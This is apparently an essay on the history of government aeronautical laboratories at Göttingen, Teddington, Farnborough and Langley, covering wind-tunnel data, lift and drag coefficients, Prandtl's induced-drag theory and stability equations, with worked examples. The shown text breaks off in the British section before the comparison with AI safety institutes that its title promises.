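# Government aeronautical laboratories and the research that designers could use, with a comparison to AI safety institutes

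## What an aircraft designer needed from a laboratory

Government aeronautical laboratories measure how air acts on wings, propellers and whole aircraft, and pass the results to aircraft designers. Between 1907 and 1945, a few of these laboratories in Germany, Britain and the United States produced wind-tunnel data, formulas and design rules that manufacturers used directly in designing their aircraft.

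The Aerodynamische Versuchsanstalt (AVA) at Göttingen began in 1907 as an institute for testing models and was for most of its life a joint foundation of the state, a scientific society and industry. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) at Teddington did much of the country's wind-tunnel work. The Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE) at Farnborough, called the Royal Aircraft Factory until 1918, combined model tests with work on full-size aircraft. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a US federal body from 1915 to 1958, had its first laboratory at Langley, Virginia. Since 2023, governments have also set up institutes to test AI systems, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which can be measured against the record of the aeronautical laboratories.

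### Choosing a wing before anything has flown

Consider a designer of about 1910 who has an engine, a rough idea of what the finished machine will weigh, and a field to land it in. The wing has to come next. Its area, its span and its airfoil (the shape of its cross-section) all need fixing before anyone can build the aircraft, let alone fly it. The lift on a wing follows the formula

L = ½ρV²S·C_L

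where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area and C_L the lift coefficient. Drag has the same form, D = ½ρV²S·C_D. The coefficients are what remains of lift and drag after dividing out size, speed and air density, so a figure from a small wing in a slow airstream can in principle serve for a large wing in a fast one. The designer can choose or look up everything else in the formula. C_L depends on the airfoil and on the angle at which the wing meets the air, and it has to come from somewhere.

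Suppose the aircraft weighs 600 kg, which is a force of 5,886 newtons, and must still fly at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) just before it touches down. Air at sea level has a density of about 1.225 kg per cubic metre, so ½ρV² is 245 newtons per square metre. At its slowest flying speed, the wing works at its maximum lift coefficient. If the designer believes that coefficient is 1.2, the wing area must be 5,886 ÷ (245 × 1.2), or about 20 square metres.

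| True maximum C_L | Area needed to land at 72 km/h | Landing speed with the 20 m² wing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 (20% lower than assumed) | 25.0 m² | 80 km/h |
| 1.20 (as assumed) | 20.0 m² | 72 km/h |
| 1.44 (20% higher than assumed) | 16.7 m² | 66 km/h |

If the lift coefficient is 20 percent lower than the designer assumed, the wing needs 25 percent more area, because the required area varies inversely with C_L. The larger wing adds weight, so it must be slightly larger still. If the designer discovers the shortfall only after building the aircraft, the aircraft will land 12 percent faster, with 25 percent more kinetic energy to lose on the ground.

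Errors in drag affect the other end of the speed range. The power needed to fly level is drag times speed, so it grows with the cube of speed. If the drag coefficient of the whole aircraft is 20 percent higher than the designer assumed, the same engine gives a top speed about 6 percent lower. That penalty is milder, but it would still matter to the maker of a racing or military aircraft.

Designers could not get the missing numbers from theory, so somebody had to measure them. *Engineer in Charge* (Hansen, 1987), a history of the Langley laboratory, describes the wing theory that Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski developed before the First World War. It gave rough values for how quickly lift grows with angle and for a wing's tendency to pitch, and little else. Maximum lift and most of the drag of an airfoil depend on the air's viscosity, its internal friction. Engineers still could not calculate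 such flows for practical wings in the 1930s, according to a passage from the engineer and historian Vincenti (1990) in *eng qua eng*, an online collection of writing by engineers.

### How a wind tunnel works

Air flowing past a stationary wing exerts the same forces on it as still air exerts on a wing moving at the same speed, so a wind tunnel can hold a model in place and move the air. Francis Wenham built the first known tunnel for the Aeronautical Society of Great Britain in 1871. It was a wooden box, 12 feet long and 18 inches on a side, with a steam-powered fan that drove air through it. Later tunnels kept its main parts: a fan to move the air, a test section to hold the model, and a balance to measure the forces on it.

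The Wright brothers showed how useful a wind tunnel could be to a designer. Their glider tests of 1901 revealed major errors in the published aerodynamic data. They built a makeshift tunnel from a starch box, then a better one of wood, and measured the lift of nearly 200 airfoil models. According to Hansen, the measurements gave them much of the critical information for their successful glider of 1902 and the powered aeroplane of 1903.

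Most early tunnels drew air from the room or the open and let it out again. The engineer Gustave Eiffel's 1909 tunnel in Paris worked this way. It was 1.5 metres across and reached 20 metres per second; his next one, at Auteuil, reached 32. In 1908, Ludwig Prandtl's staff at Göttingen finished a tunnel that returned the air to the fan through a closed circuit, with vanes to turn it at the corners. This recovered some of the air's energy and, with better screens and honeycombs, gave a more even stream. A second Göttingen tunnel, completed in 1916, had a settling chamber ahead of the model to calm the air, followed by a narrowing passage to speed it up.

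The operator tests a wing at a series of angles, reading lift and drag from the balance at each one and dividing both by ½ρV² and by the area of the model to get the coefficients C_L and C_D. Plotting C_L upward and C_D across, with one point for each angle, gives the lift-drag curve, which shows a designer most of a wing's aerodynamic properties. The top of the curve is the maximum lift coefficient, beyond which the flow breaks away from the upper surface and the wing stalls. The leftmost point is the minimum drag. A straight line from the origin that just touches the curve marks the angle with the most lift per unit of drag. If the ratio of lift to drag at that angle is 8 for the complete aircraft, the 600 kg machine needs 736 newtons of thrust to stay level, and with the engine stopped it glides 8 metres forward for each metre down.

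The curve strictly applies only to wings of one aspect ratio (span squared divided by area). A longer, narrower wing with the same airfoil has less drag at the same lift, and designers at first had no reliable way to convert one wing's curve into the other's. Differences in size were a worse problem.

### Why a small model can mislead

In the 1880s Osborne Reynolds, of the University of Manchester, studied water flowing through pipes and found that the pattern of flow depended on a single ratio:

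Re = ρVd/μ

Here μ is the viscosity of the fluid and d is a length, which for a wing is usually the chord, the straight-line distance from leading to trailing edge. Two wings of the same shape have similar flows when their Reynolds numbers are equal, leaving aside compressibility and the turbulence of the stream. When the Reynolds numbers differ, the coefficients may differ too, and engineers call that change the scale effect. It remains even though the formula for C_L divides out size and speed.

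A model wing with a chord of 5 inches (0.127 metres) might be tested in air at ordinary pressure, with a viscosity of about 1.79 × 10⁻⁵ kg per metre-second. Its Reynolds number would be about 174,000 at the 20 metres per second of Eiffel's first tunnel and about 278,000 at the 32 metres per second of his second. The designer's 20-square-metre wing might have a chord of 2 metres, giving a Reynolds number of 2.7 million at landing speed. The second tunnel thus reaches about a tenth of the full-size value, the proportion that Hansen gives as usual for tunnels working at atmospheric pressure.

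Running the tunnel faster does not close that gap, because the 5-inch model would need an airstream of 315 metres per second. That is close to the speed of sound, where the air's compressibility also changes the flow. A model with a 2-metre chord would need an enormous tunnel and a great deal of power. The remaining option is to change the fluid, which the NACA did in the 1920s by compressing the air in the tunnel.

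The scale effect reversed the ranking of some airfoils, so designers could not correct for it by adjusting every airfoil's figures by the same amount. Air next to a wing forms a thin, slow boundary layer, which has to advance against rising pressure over the rear of the upper surface. At the low Reynolds numbers of the small tunnels, this layer separated early from thick airfoils and spoiled their performance. Thin airfoils with a strongly curved mean line (high camber) performed best. A designer who picked the airfoil with the best test results could therefore be picking the wrong shape.

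Hansen connects this with the look of First World War aircraft. Apart from some advanced Junkers and Fokker types, nearly all of them had extremely thin wings, too shallow to be stiff on their own, and needed external struts, wires and cables to hold them together, which added drag. The tunnels were only partly responsible. The Wrights had succeeded with a long slender wing and others had followed them, so the measurements seemed to confirm what designers already believed.

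### Data that work before anyone can explain them

Walter Vincenti spent much of his second career, as a historian of technology at Stanford, arguing against the idea that designers should wait for science to explain the flow. He had worked for the NACA from 1940 to 1957 at its Ames laboratory in California, where his team turned tunnel readings into "results of immediate use to airplane manufacturers", according to the Society for the History of Technology's *Walter Vincenti*.

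In "What Engineers Know", a 1997 interview in *Invention & Technology*, Walter Vincenti says that one has to look hard for cases in which theory came before practice. Thermodynamics, for example, grew out of attempts to explain steam engines that people had already built. Vincenti was first drawn into studying history by the propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley ran at Stanford from 1916 to 1926. They used parameter variation, which means measuring performance repeatedly while systematically changing the dimensions or conditions. A designer can choose a propeller from such measurements without a complete theory of why one blade does better than another.

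The same interview includes an older example from outside aviation. In the 1840s Robert Stephenson needed a railway bridge across the Menai Strait in Wales and chose a design that no one had built before, two wrought-iron box beams with spans of 450 feet. He and his colleagues ran tests and found that the main danger was that the upper plates would buckle under compression, a problem engineers had not studied before. Only a few more bridges of this type were built, but engineers later applied the knowledge about thin-walled structures, which had no theory behind it, to cranes, ships' hulls and eventually aircraft.

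Vincenti distinguishes this from science by its purpose. A scientist runs an experiment to learn how the world behaves, while an engineer may run the same experiment with the same care in order to design a wing, a bridge or an engine. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) shows how this purpose changes the question even when the subject is a theory. In 1946 Allen Puckett of the California Institute of Technology published calculations for triangular wings in supersonic flight, which implied that moving the thickest part of the wing forward would lower the drag. Vincenti's group at Ames tested two such wings at about one and a half times the speed of sound and measured higher drag on the one with its thickest line farther forward, at 20 percent of the chord, than on the one with it at 50 percent.

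Puckett's theory left out viscosity, so the group suspected friction. They borrowed a technique from Farnborough, coating the model with a liquid that dries faster where the boundary layer is turbulent (irregular) than where it is laminar (smooth). After a month of adapting it to their tunnel, they found that the flow was laminar over about a quarter of the forward wing and about three quarters of the other. A laminar layer causes much less friction. The shape that lowered the pressure drag had raised the friction drag by a larger amount. The Ames group's aim was to learn whether a designer could safely calculate with Puckett's theory, not to refute it, and they found that it covered only part of the drag.

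Designers can use data without an explanation, but the explanation shows which other designs the data apply to. If the Ames group had stopped at the two drag readings, a designer with a third wing shape would not have known what to expect. The thin airfoils of 1914 posed the same problem, with a worse outcome, because nobody then understood the flow well enough to see that the ranking would fail on a larger wing.

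Vincenti's 1990 book sorts what designers know into six kinds: fundamental design concepts, criteria and specifications, theoretical tools, quantitative data, practical considerations, and "design instrumentalities", roughly the procedures and judgement that designing requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* entry accepts the data and the theoretical tools as clear enough but doubts his claim that the other four are knowledge of what to do rather than of how things are. *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge*, by Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, calls the scheme the most influential classification of engineering knowledge but objects that it has no proper place for methods, the explicit step-by-step procedures that engineers teach each other. This omission matters for laboratories because a good way of testing can be as useful to others as the test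 results. However, the laboratories mainly produced coefficients and formulas, which fall under quantitative data and theoretical tools, the two categories that the critics dispute least.

### Three tests for a laboratory result

Designers can use research only if they can apply it to a new product without repeating the research. This requirement can be divided into three questions.

A designer needed results that could be transferred to a new design. A report that one aircraft lands at 80 km/h helps mainly its owner. A lift-drag curve for its airfoil helps anyone who wants to use that airfoil, and a rule for adapting the curve to other spans and areas helps even more people.

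A designer needed to know whether a test result could be trusted at full size, given the difference in Reynolds number and every other difference between the test and flight. A warning about the range over which a figure held was very useful, since a designer could allow for an error of known size.

Secrecy and delay can keep designers from using a laboratory's research, and so can the form it takes. Hansen judged that the mathematics for turning the known flow around a circle into the flow around an airfoil was too difficult for the average engineer, so most designers could not have used it even if they had the paper.

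A result can satisfy two of these and still do harm by failing the third. By the end of the First World War, nearly every wing section in use was one of five or six airfoils from the European laboratories or a close derivative. Designers had obtained these airfoils and used them on one new aircraft after another, relying on tests run at a tenth of the Reynolds number of actual flight.

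## Göttingen, 1907 to 1937: test data and the formulas that made them transferable

During the First World War, Ludwig Prandtl and his staff at Göttingen, whose institute had started with work on airships, found a formula for converting a wing's lift-drag curve from one aspect ratio to another. An engineer could work through it on a slide rule in a minute.

### An institute for airship models

In May 1906, German industrialists, politicians and officers formed a society to study motorized airships. The early Zeppelins and the rival Parseval type looked useful for war if they could be improved. *Ludwig Prandtl and the growth of fluid mechanics in Germany* (Eckert, 2017) describes how Felix Klein, a well-connected mathematician at Göttingen, saw a chance to establish applied research at his university. In December 1906 he offered the society a three-year project to test airship models in a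 wind tunnel. The society paid for it, and the project became permanent.

Klein already had a director for it in Prandtl. He, the industrialist Henry von Böttinger of the Bayer dye works and the Prussian official Friedrich Althoff had brought Prandtl to Göttingen in 1904 (Epple 2002, *Rechnen, Messen, Führen*). Prandtl had trained as a mechanical engineer. In 1901 he had worked in a machine factory, where a system for sucking up wood shavings used too much power because the air separated from the walls of its pipes. He redesigned the joints, but kept wondering why a flow would separate from a wall. In 1904 he explained it with the theory of the boundary layer.

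The first tunnel stood in a small hut on the edge of the town. Its closed circuit let a 30-horsepower fan drive air through a channel almost two metres square, but only at about 10 metres per second, half the speed of Eiffel's first tunnel. Prandtl's staff later added a nozzle that raised the speed to about 25 metres per second, which let them check some surprising figures from Eiffel for the drag of spheres.

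Prandtl wanted more from the airship tests than a list of good shapes. His assistant Georg Fuhrmann designed six hulls of the same diameter and volume, using a method from the theory of frictionless flow that gives both the shape of a hull and the pressure at every point on it. He then measured the pressures on models of the hulls in the tunnel. The calculations and measurements agreed closely over the front of the models but not towards the stern, because the boundary layer broke away there and formed vortices. Fuhrmann could therefore attribute part of the drag to skin friction and part to the wake. Prandtl later treated wings in much the same way, calculating the part of the drag that frictionless theory could predict and attributing the rest of the measured drag to friction.

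### What the army paid for, and what the firms received

In 1915 the ministry of culture, the army, the navy and the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, a foundation that ran research institutes, set up a larger model-testing institute at Göttingen for war work. The war ministry paid for the second tunnel, which began operating in March 1917. Its fan had ten times the power of the old one and drove the air at up to 200 km/h through a test section about two metres across. The air left a nozzle as a free jet, flowed past the model in the open and entered a collecting funnel. An automatic pressure balance kept the speed steady.

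The higher speed narrowed the gap in Reynolds number between model and full-size wings. A model wing with a chord of 20 centimetres reaches a Reynolds number of about 137,000 at 10 metres per second and about 760,000 at 200 km/h. The higher number is still little more than a quarter of the value for a full-size wing at landing speed.

The army's aircraft-testing branch at Adlershof, near Berlin, sent contracts to Göttingen. Prandtl's staff measured models of aeroplanes and their parts, calibrated airspeed instruments and looked for the best shape for a bomb. According to Eckert, they tested hundreds of wing sections under these contracts. When the German mathematicians' association asked what its members were doing for the war, Prandtl replied that he and his students worked almost entirely for the army, mostly on routine tasks such as reading balance scales. By early 1918 the institute served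 only the army and navy, according to *Zwischen Weltkrieg, Versailler Vertrag und Wiederaufrüstung*, a history of the institute up to the first Nazi years.

Some of its results appeared openly in an aviation journal, the *Zeitschrift für Flugtechnik und Motorluftschiffahrt*. Prandtl's assistant Albert Betz published a theory of biplanes there in 1914, and the journal still carried contributions from Göttingen in 1917, in the middle of the war. Other results went into the *Technische Berichte* (technical reports) of the Flugzeugmeisterei, the army's aircraft procurement office. Among them was a paper by Prandtl on the drag of biplanes and triplanes.

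The theory behind the test results was harder to get. In May 1918 an aircraft manufacturer asked Prandtl why certain results had appeared without a reference to a publication. Prandtl answered that he had presented the theory of the single wing only in lectures and seminars and had not yet published it. Without the theory, a manufacturer could use the numbers for wings that Göttingen had tested, but could not check the reasoning or extend it to a wing of his own. Prandtl did not publish the theory until after the war, in the proceedings of the Göttingen academy.

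### Why the span of a wing changes its drag

The theory begins with an imaginary wing of infinite span. Air moves faster over a lifting wing than under it, as if a rotating flow around the wing were added to the oncoming stream. The strength of that rotation is the circulation, Γ, and each metre of span carries a lift of ρVΓ. Kutta and Joukowski had worked out how large Γ must be for certain airfoils. In 1914 Betz checked their theory on a hollow sheet-metal wing that reached from one side wall to the other, so that air could not escape around the tips. The measured pressures agreed well with the calculated ones, though the lift was slightly lower than in theory. The wing also had a very small drag over the useful range of angles, where the theory gave none, and Prandtl attributed it to viscosity.

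Engineers had long known that a real wing, especially a short one, has much more drag than that. Lift decreases towards the tips because air flows round them from the high pressure below to the low pressure above, but this loss of lift was too small to account for the drag they measured.

Prandtl's explanation starts from a rule of frictionless flow, that circulation cannot simply stop in mid-air. Where the wing ends, the rotation has to continue downstream as a trailing vortex behind each half of the wing. Between these vortices the air sinks, with a velocity *w*. The wing therefore flies in a stream that comes at it from slightly above, at an angle of about *w*/V. This has two consequences:

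- The wing needs a larger angle of attack to produce the same lift, because part of the angle is lost to the sinking air.
- Lift acts at right angles to the local stream, so it leans backwards by the angle *w*/V, and its backward component is a drag of L·*w*/V.

Prandtl called this induced drag because the mathematics resembles that of electric currents and the magnetic fields around them. It would exist even in air without friction.

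To calculate *w*, he replaced the wing with a single line that carries the lift, and let the vortices run straight back from it. He assumed that each slice of the wing behaves like a slice of an endless wing placed in the tilted stream. The lift varies along the span, so a small vortex leaves the line wherever Γ changes, and all of them contribute to the sinking air at any point *x′*:

w(x′) = (1/4π) ∫ (dΓ/dx) · dx/(x′ − x)

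For a long time Prandtl's group could not find a distribution of lift that gave a sensible answer. Then they tried one shaped like half an ellipse, with the most lift in the middle and none at the tips, and *w* came out the same everywhere along the span:

w = 2L/(πρVb²)

where *b* is the span. Dividing by V, inserting the lift formula and writing A for the aspect ratio b²/S gives the angle lost to the sinking air, in radians, as C_L/(πA). The induced drag coefficient is the lift coefficient times that angle:

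C_Di = C_L²/(πA)

No other distribution produces less induced drag for the same lift, span and speed, so the formula gives a lower limit. It also contains nothing about the airfoil. Everything that depends on the shape of the section goes into the remainder, which Prandtl called the profile drag:

C_D = C_Dp + C_L²/(πA)

### Converting a test from one wing to another

Suppose that a laboratory has tested an airfoil on a model with an aspect ratio of 5, and the designer wants a wing with an aspect ratio of 8. The profile drag stays the same at the same lift coefficient, so the designer subtracts the induced drag of the first wing and adds that of the second. The angle needs the same treatment:

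C_D(8) = C_D(5) − (C_L²/π)(1/5 − 1/8)

α(8) = α(5) − (C_L/π)(1/5 − 1/8)

with the angles in radians. At a lift coefficient of 1, the induced drag coefficient falls from 1/(5π), or about 0.064, to 1/(8π), or about 0.040. The angle falls by 0.024 radians, which is about 1.4 degrees.

| Lift coefficient | Induced drag coefficient at A = 5 | Induced drag coefficient at A = 8 | Reduction in angle of attack |
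|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0025 | 0.0016 | 0.3° |
| 0.5 | 0.0159 | 0.0099 | 0.7° |
| 1.0 | 0.0637 | 0.0398 | 1.4° |

If the model had a total drag coefficient of 0.080 at a lift coefficient of 1 and an angle of 8 degrees, its profile drag coefficient would be 0.016. The longer wing would then have a drag coefficient of 0.056 at 6.6 degrees, and its lift-to-drag ratio would be about 18, compared with 12.5 for the model. The designer can repeat this calculation for each measured point to get the longer wing's lift-drag curve.

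The formula also helps a designer who has not yet chosen an airfoil. For the 600 kg aircraft with a 20-square-metre wing, flying at 20 metres per second, raising the aspect ratio from 5 to 8 increases the span from 10 metres to 12.6 and reduces the induced drag from about 450 newtons to about 280. At twice the speed both drag figures drop to a quarter, so the longer wing saves only about 42 newtons instead of 170. The designer can compare that saving with the weight of the extra span, and can see why a long wing matters more for climbing than for racing.

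### Seven wings and one curve

*Applications of Modern Hydrodynamics to Aeronautics*, which Prandtl wrote at the NACA's request and the committee's staff translated, describes how his group compared the formula with measurements. In 1913 their airfoils were poor, and they could establish only that the real drag exceeded the theoretical minimum. In 1915 they repeated the comparison with better airfoils. Plotted against lift, the induced drag forms a parabola, and the measured curve ran parallel to it over the whole range in which the airfoil worked well. The gap between the two curves was the profile drag.

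Prandtl's group then tested the same section on wings with aspect ratios from 1 to 7. At a given lift, the short wings had much more drag, so the measured curves of lift against drag lay far apart. When the group subtracted the calculated induced drag from each wing's measured drag, the remainder was almost the same for all the wings at the same lift coefficient. When they converted the measurements to an aspect ratio of 5, the points fell almost onto one curve.

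This is strong evidence because Prandtl had not adjusted any constant in the formula to fit the tests. The most doubtful case is the square wing. Prandtl warned that a single lifting line is a poor substitute for a wing as deep as it is wide, but few designers wanted to build such a wing.

The treatise also covered pairs of wings, which mattered because most aircraft then were biplanes. Each wing flies in air that the other pushes down, and the theory can be used to calculate the resulting extra drag from the lift, the spans and the gap between the wings. The same calculation works for an aircraft near the ground if a mirror image of the wing is placed below the ground, but the result is a reduction in drag. Prandtl thought many early aircraft could fly only near the ground because their engines could overcome the reduced drag there but not the full drag higher up.

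The conversion did not correct for the scale effect. Profile drag and maximum lift still came from tests of a small model at a low Reynolds number, and the theory had no formula for maximum lift. If a test of a thin airfoil was misleading, the results converted to another span were misleading too, even though the conversion itself was accurate.

### Racing cars, tram brakes and a ski jumper

The army and navy stopped funding the institute when the war ended. The Treaty of Versailles, signed in June 1919, prohibited German aviation research until 1922, along with the building of high-performance aeroplanes and aircraft engines. The institute nearly closed. It also got its lasting name, Aerodynamische Versuchsanstalt, which Eckert dates to 1919 and *Zwischen Weltkrieg, Versailler Vertrag und Wiederaufrüstung* to May 1920.

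The Göttingen laboratory sold time in its wind tunnels to stay open. *From the car to the tram brake*, an article from the archive of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), lists some of the customers. In 1921 Edmund Rumpler, who had designed aircraft until the end of the war, brought a teardrop-shaped car. Daimler sent models of racing cars. Betz measured locomotives with and without deflectors around 1920, and in 1928 a Berlin tram company ordered tests that extended to brakes and sand spreaders. Vacuum cleaner makers wanted to know how much air passed through their dust bags. In 1927 the Swiss Ski Federation asked what posture was best for a ski jumper in flight, so the staff built a dummy and put it in the tunnel.

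Some of this work produced useful results. Coal prices rose after French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923, and Betz applied what he knew about propellers to windmills, publishing a book on the design of their blades in 1926. But a report on one manufacturer's dust bags was of little use to wing designers.

In August 1923, at the height of the German inflation, Prandtl wrote that the institute was not a state body and that its grants from the government and the Kaiser Wilhelm Society had not kept up with rising prices. It therefore had to earn nearly all its running costs from private test work, and its own research had for a time become secondary. The business was doing well, and orders from Germany and abroad had let it increase its staff from 15 to 25.

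The Allies relaxed the restrictions in 1925, and in the same year the Kaiser Wilhelm Society reorganized the institute into two parts. Prandtl directed the whole institute and ran a department for research into fluid flow, while Betz, his deputy, ran the AVA and its contract work. The AVA still relied heavily on clients outside aviation. The navy was giving the institute contracts again by the middle of the 1920s, and the army and navy placed direct orders before the end of the decade. Ernst-August Müller, later a professor at Göttingen, wrote in his preface to Vogel-Prandtl (2014), *Ludwig Prandtl*, a biography by Prandtl's daughter, that the new institute left Prandtl "freed from the constraints of external demands". That may be true of Prandtl's own department, but it is not true of the AVA.

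Epple reconstructed the accounts of the double institute for three years of the Depression, in Reichsmarks:

| Financial year | Total budget | Kaiser Wilhelm Society | Ministry for aviation matters | Private sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931/32 | 396,885 | 126,000 | 31,885 | 115,448 |
| 1932/33 | 301,184 | 130,000 | 14,832 | 69,388 |
| 1933/34 | 370,144 | 190,000 | 52,172 | 97,359 |

The ministry is the transport ministry in the first two rows and the new Air Ministry in the third. The table leaves out smaller items. Private income fell by 40 percent in one year, so an institute that depended on it could hardly plan a long programme of research.

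### What the institute still published

Göttingen nevertheless published a great deal. In 1921 Prandtl began a series for engineers, the *Ergebnisse* ("Results") of the institute, which combined the wartime measurements with a summary of the wing theory. The series gave designers both the curves and the formulas for converting them. The first volume sold out and the publisher reprinted it.

The second volume, in 1923, reprinted the wartime paper on the drag of biplanes and triplanes because the army's technical reports were out of print. It added tests of the conversion formulas for biplanes and of a correction for wings that are large relative to the tunnel's air jet. Designers could judge from these tests how far to trust the institute's methods. The third volume, *Ergebnisse der aerodynamischen Versuchsanstalt zu Göttingen, Lfg 3* (1927), had 166 pages and 149 figures. The fourth, in 1932,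 had 127 numerical tables. It included new airfoil measurements, studies on how to join a low wing to a fuselage, and work on roof ventilators, gasholders and the wind pressure on buildings.

The intervals between the volumes grew from two years to four and then five. In 1923 Prandtl blamed economic difficulties for the delay, and most of the results in that year's volume were already more than a year old. In 1932 he and Betz again mentioned the unsettled economy, but gave more weight to other publications that had kept their staff busy, especially a large handbook of experimental physics. Contract work was therefore only one cause of the delays.

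Public funding did not in itself prevent publication either. The transport ministry gave the institute annual grants for aviation research in these years, and in 1927 and 1928 it financed a new tunnel for testing propellers. The staff could lower the air pressure in this tunnel. Thinner air takes less power to move, so a modest motor could spin a model propeller until its tips approached the speed of sound. In the 1932 volume, Betz gave floor plans of the whole installation and his reasons for each choice, including the drawbacks, in enough detail that another laboratory could have used the account to build its own.

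Readers without a large scientific library nearby could hardly obtain the original papers on the boundary layer, the wing theory and the propeller, so Prandtl and Betz (1927) reprinted them in *Vier Abhandlungen zur Hydrodynamik und Aerodynamik* at the institute's own expense. The main papers on the wing had by then been in print for most of a decade. Engineers who only wanted to convert a curve were better off with the *Ergebnisse*.

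Foreign engineers also used the material. The NACA translated Prandtl's treatise into English, and the Royal Aeronautical Society in London reviewed the first two volumes of results, *Ergebnisse der Aerodynamischen Versuchsanstalt zu Gottingen* (1926), priced at 6.50 marks. Anyone who bought the volumes could build a wing with a Göttingen section without asking the institute. Foreign customers also ordered tests directly, including the Swedish and Norwegian armed forces in 1931 and 1932.

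### Under the Air Ministry

The Nazi government ended the shortage of money. It approved new buildings and more staff in 1933. In May 1934, when work began on a new tunnel, Prandtl said in a speech that the institute's equipment was out of date, mainly because it was too small, and that the governments of the previous decade had taken little interest in aviation. He said the new ministry had listened to him and wanted only the best.

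By 1937 the AVA had grown so much that it was a financial burden on the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which gave it up. The AVA came directly under the Air Ministry, with Betz as director and military and industrial contracts as its task. Prandtl kept the much smaller department for flow research, now a separate institute. That year the AVA had about 4 million Reichsmarks for new buildings alone, ten times the whole budget of the double institute in 1931/32. By the outbreak of war it employed about 350 scientists, engineers and technicians, and almost as many workers and office staff.

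The same change closed the AVA to foreigners. Epple describes its secrecy rules as quite restrictive, and they soon applied to Prandtl's institute too, so that the two staffs could keep sharing equipment and knowledge. Prandtl's researchers also published in the AVA's in-house reports. A German aircraft firm with a contract probably got more help from Göttingen than ever before, since the AVA worked closely with manufacturers and had far better tunnels. Designers abroad, who had been able to buy the earlier curves and formulas for a few marks, could no longer count on seeing new ones.

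Open publication did not stop at once. As late as 1935 Adolf Busemann, a former member of Prandtl's staff, presented the idea of the swept wing at an international conference in Rome, and a German journal printed his paper. In the 1920s, work for the makers of cars and vacuum cleaners had taken up the staff's time and delayed publication of the general results. In the 1930s the Air Ministry paid for more research than all these clients together, and it affected publication differently because it wanted the results to give German aircraft an advantage over foreign ones.

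## Britain, 1909 to 1939: Farnborough, Teddington and the quarrel with manufacturers

Unlike Göttingen, which kept its theory, model tests and contract work in one institute, Britain split the work among a committee, a physics laboratory and an army factory. The factory also designed aeroplanes, while private firms tried to sell their own designs to the army. In 1916 this led to a public quarrel and an official inquiry.

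### A committee, a laboratory and a factory

The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, announced the Advisory Committee for Aeronautics to the House of Commons in May 1909. Its president was the physicist Lord Rayleigh, and its chairman was Richard Glazebrook, the director of the NPL. The other members included army and navy officers, several scientists and the engineer Frederick Lanchester. The committee's first annual report, reprinted in NASA's *SP-4103 Model Research*, divides the work into three parts:

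- The committee studied the problems of flight, chose questions for experiment and discussed how to apply the answers.
- The NPL did the experiments, in a new department at Teddington.
- The Admiralty and the War Office built and used the aircraft.

The government told Parliament that the committee had no duty "either to construct or invent". Its job was to consider problems that the navy and army brought to it. Aircraft firms had no formal place in this scheme, although the committee held one of its first ten meetings at the Vickers works in Barrow.

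The NPL already knew how to test models. Thomas Stanton, who ran its engineering department, had studied the force of the wind on bridges and roofs by putting small models in a current of air, according to the Farnborough Air Sciences Museum's *National Physical Laboratory (NPL) Reports*. *Aeronautical Research at the NPL* puts the Treasury's first grant for aeronautics at only £1,923 13s 5d, for the last seven months of 1909.

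In the autumn of 1909 the War Office raised its aviation budget from £6,000 to £36,000 and put an engineer, Mervyn O'Gorman, in charge of the army's Balloon Factory at Farnborough (History of War, *Royal Aircraft Factory (R.A.F.)*). The factory became the Royal Aircraft Factory in 1912. F. M. Green, who came from the Daimler company in 1910 to run the design work, recalled that his staff began to calculate the stresses in an aircraft and to test the strength of complete structures, and that calculations of stability "began to take the place of inspired guesses" (quoted in Rood, 2020, *The Royal Aircraft Establishment Farnborough*).

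### From Bryan's equations to the B.E.2c

An aeroplane is inherently stable if it returns to steady flight after a gust without any action by the pilot. The Wrights had not wanted this and relied on the pilot's skill, but many Europeans did. The historian Charles Gibbs-Smith called the two schools the airmen and the chauffeurs, because the Europeans thought of an aeroplane as a winged car that needed only steering. According to Invention & Technology's *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?*, the European view grew out of a century of experiments with models, which had no pilot and could not fly without stability.

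George Hartley Bryan, a mathematician at Bangor in Wales, published a book in 1911 that gave engineers a way to calculate an aircraft's stability. *Stability in theory in the laboratory and in the air* argues that Bryan's colleague William Ellis Williams deserves more credit, since Williams photographed the motions that the theory predicted.

Suppose that a gust changes an aeroplane's forward speed by *u* and its vertical speed by *w*, and starts the nose turning up or down at a rate *q*. If these changes are small, the extra forces on the aeroplane are roughly proportional to them. The extra moment that turns the nose is then

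M = M_u·u + M_w·w + M_q·q

M_u, M_w and M_q are derivatives, each of which gives the change in the moment for one unit of change in the motion. Two more equations of this kind, for the forward and vertical forces, bring the number of derivatives to nine. Sideways, rolling and yawing motions need another nine. Combining the first nine with Newton's laws, and looking for motions that grow or fade as e^(λt), gives an equation for λ:

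Aλ⁴ + Bλ³ + Cλ² + Dλ + E = 0

The five coefficients depend on the derivatives, the aeroplane's mass and how that mass is distributed. A disturbance dies away if every solution for λ has a negative real part. An engineer can check this without solving the equation by using a rule that Edward Routh had worked out in the nineteenth century. All five coefficients must have the same sign, taken here as positive, and BCD − AD² − B²E must be greater than zero.

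Theory could not supply reliable values of the derivatives for a real aeroplane, so Leonard Bairstow and his colleagues at the NPL measured them on models. Some derivatives, such as M_w, need only a balance to measure the turning moment on the model at several angles to the stream. M_q is harder to measure because it appears only while the model is turning. One method is to hold the model on a pivot and springs, set it swinging and time how quickly the swings die out. If the moment of inertia is *I* and the swings shrink by half in a time *t*, the total damping is 2I·ln 2/t, and subtracting the friction of the apparatus gives the damping due to the air.

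A model with a moment of inertia of 0.01 kg·m² whose swings halve in amplitude every half second has a damping of about 0.028 newton-metre-seconds. Damping is proportional to the speed and to the fourth power of the size. If the aeroplane is ten times as large as the model and flies twice as fast as the air in the tunnel, its damping is 20,000 times as great, or about 550 newton-metre-seconds, ignoring any scale effect. The designer can put that figure into Bryan's equations.

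The designer can also change the derivatives. A larger tailplane, or one farther from the wing, strengthens both the damping and the moment that brings the nose back. A fixed fin does the same for yaw. Wings that slope upwards towards the tips make an aeroplane roll out of a sideslip.

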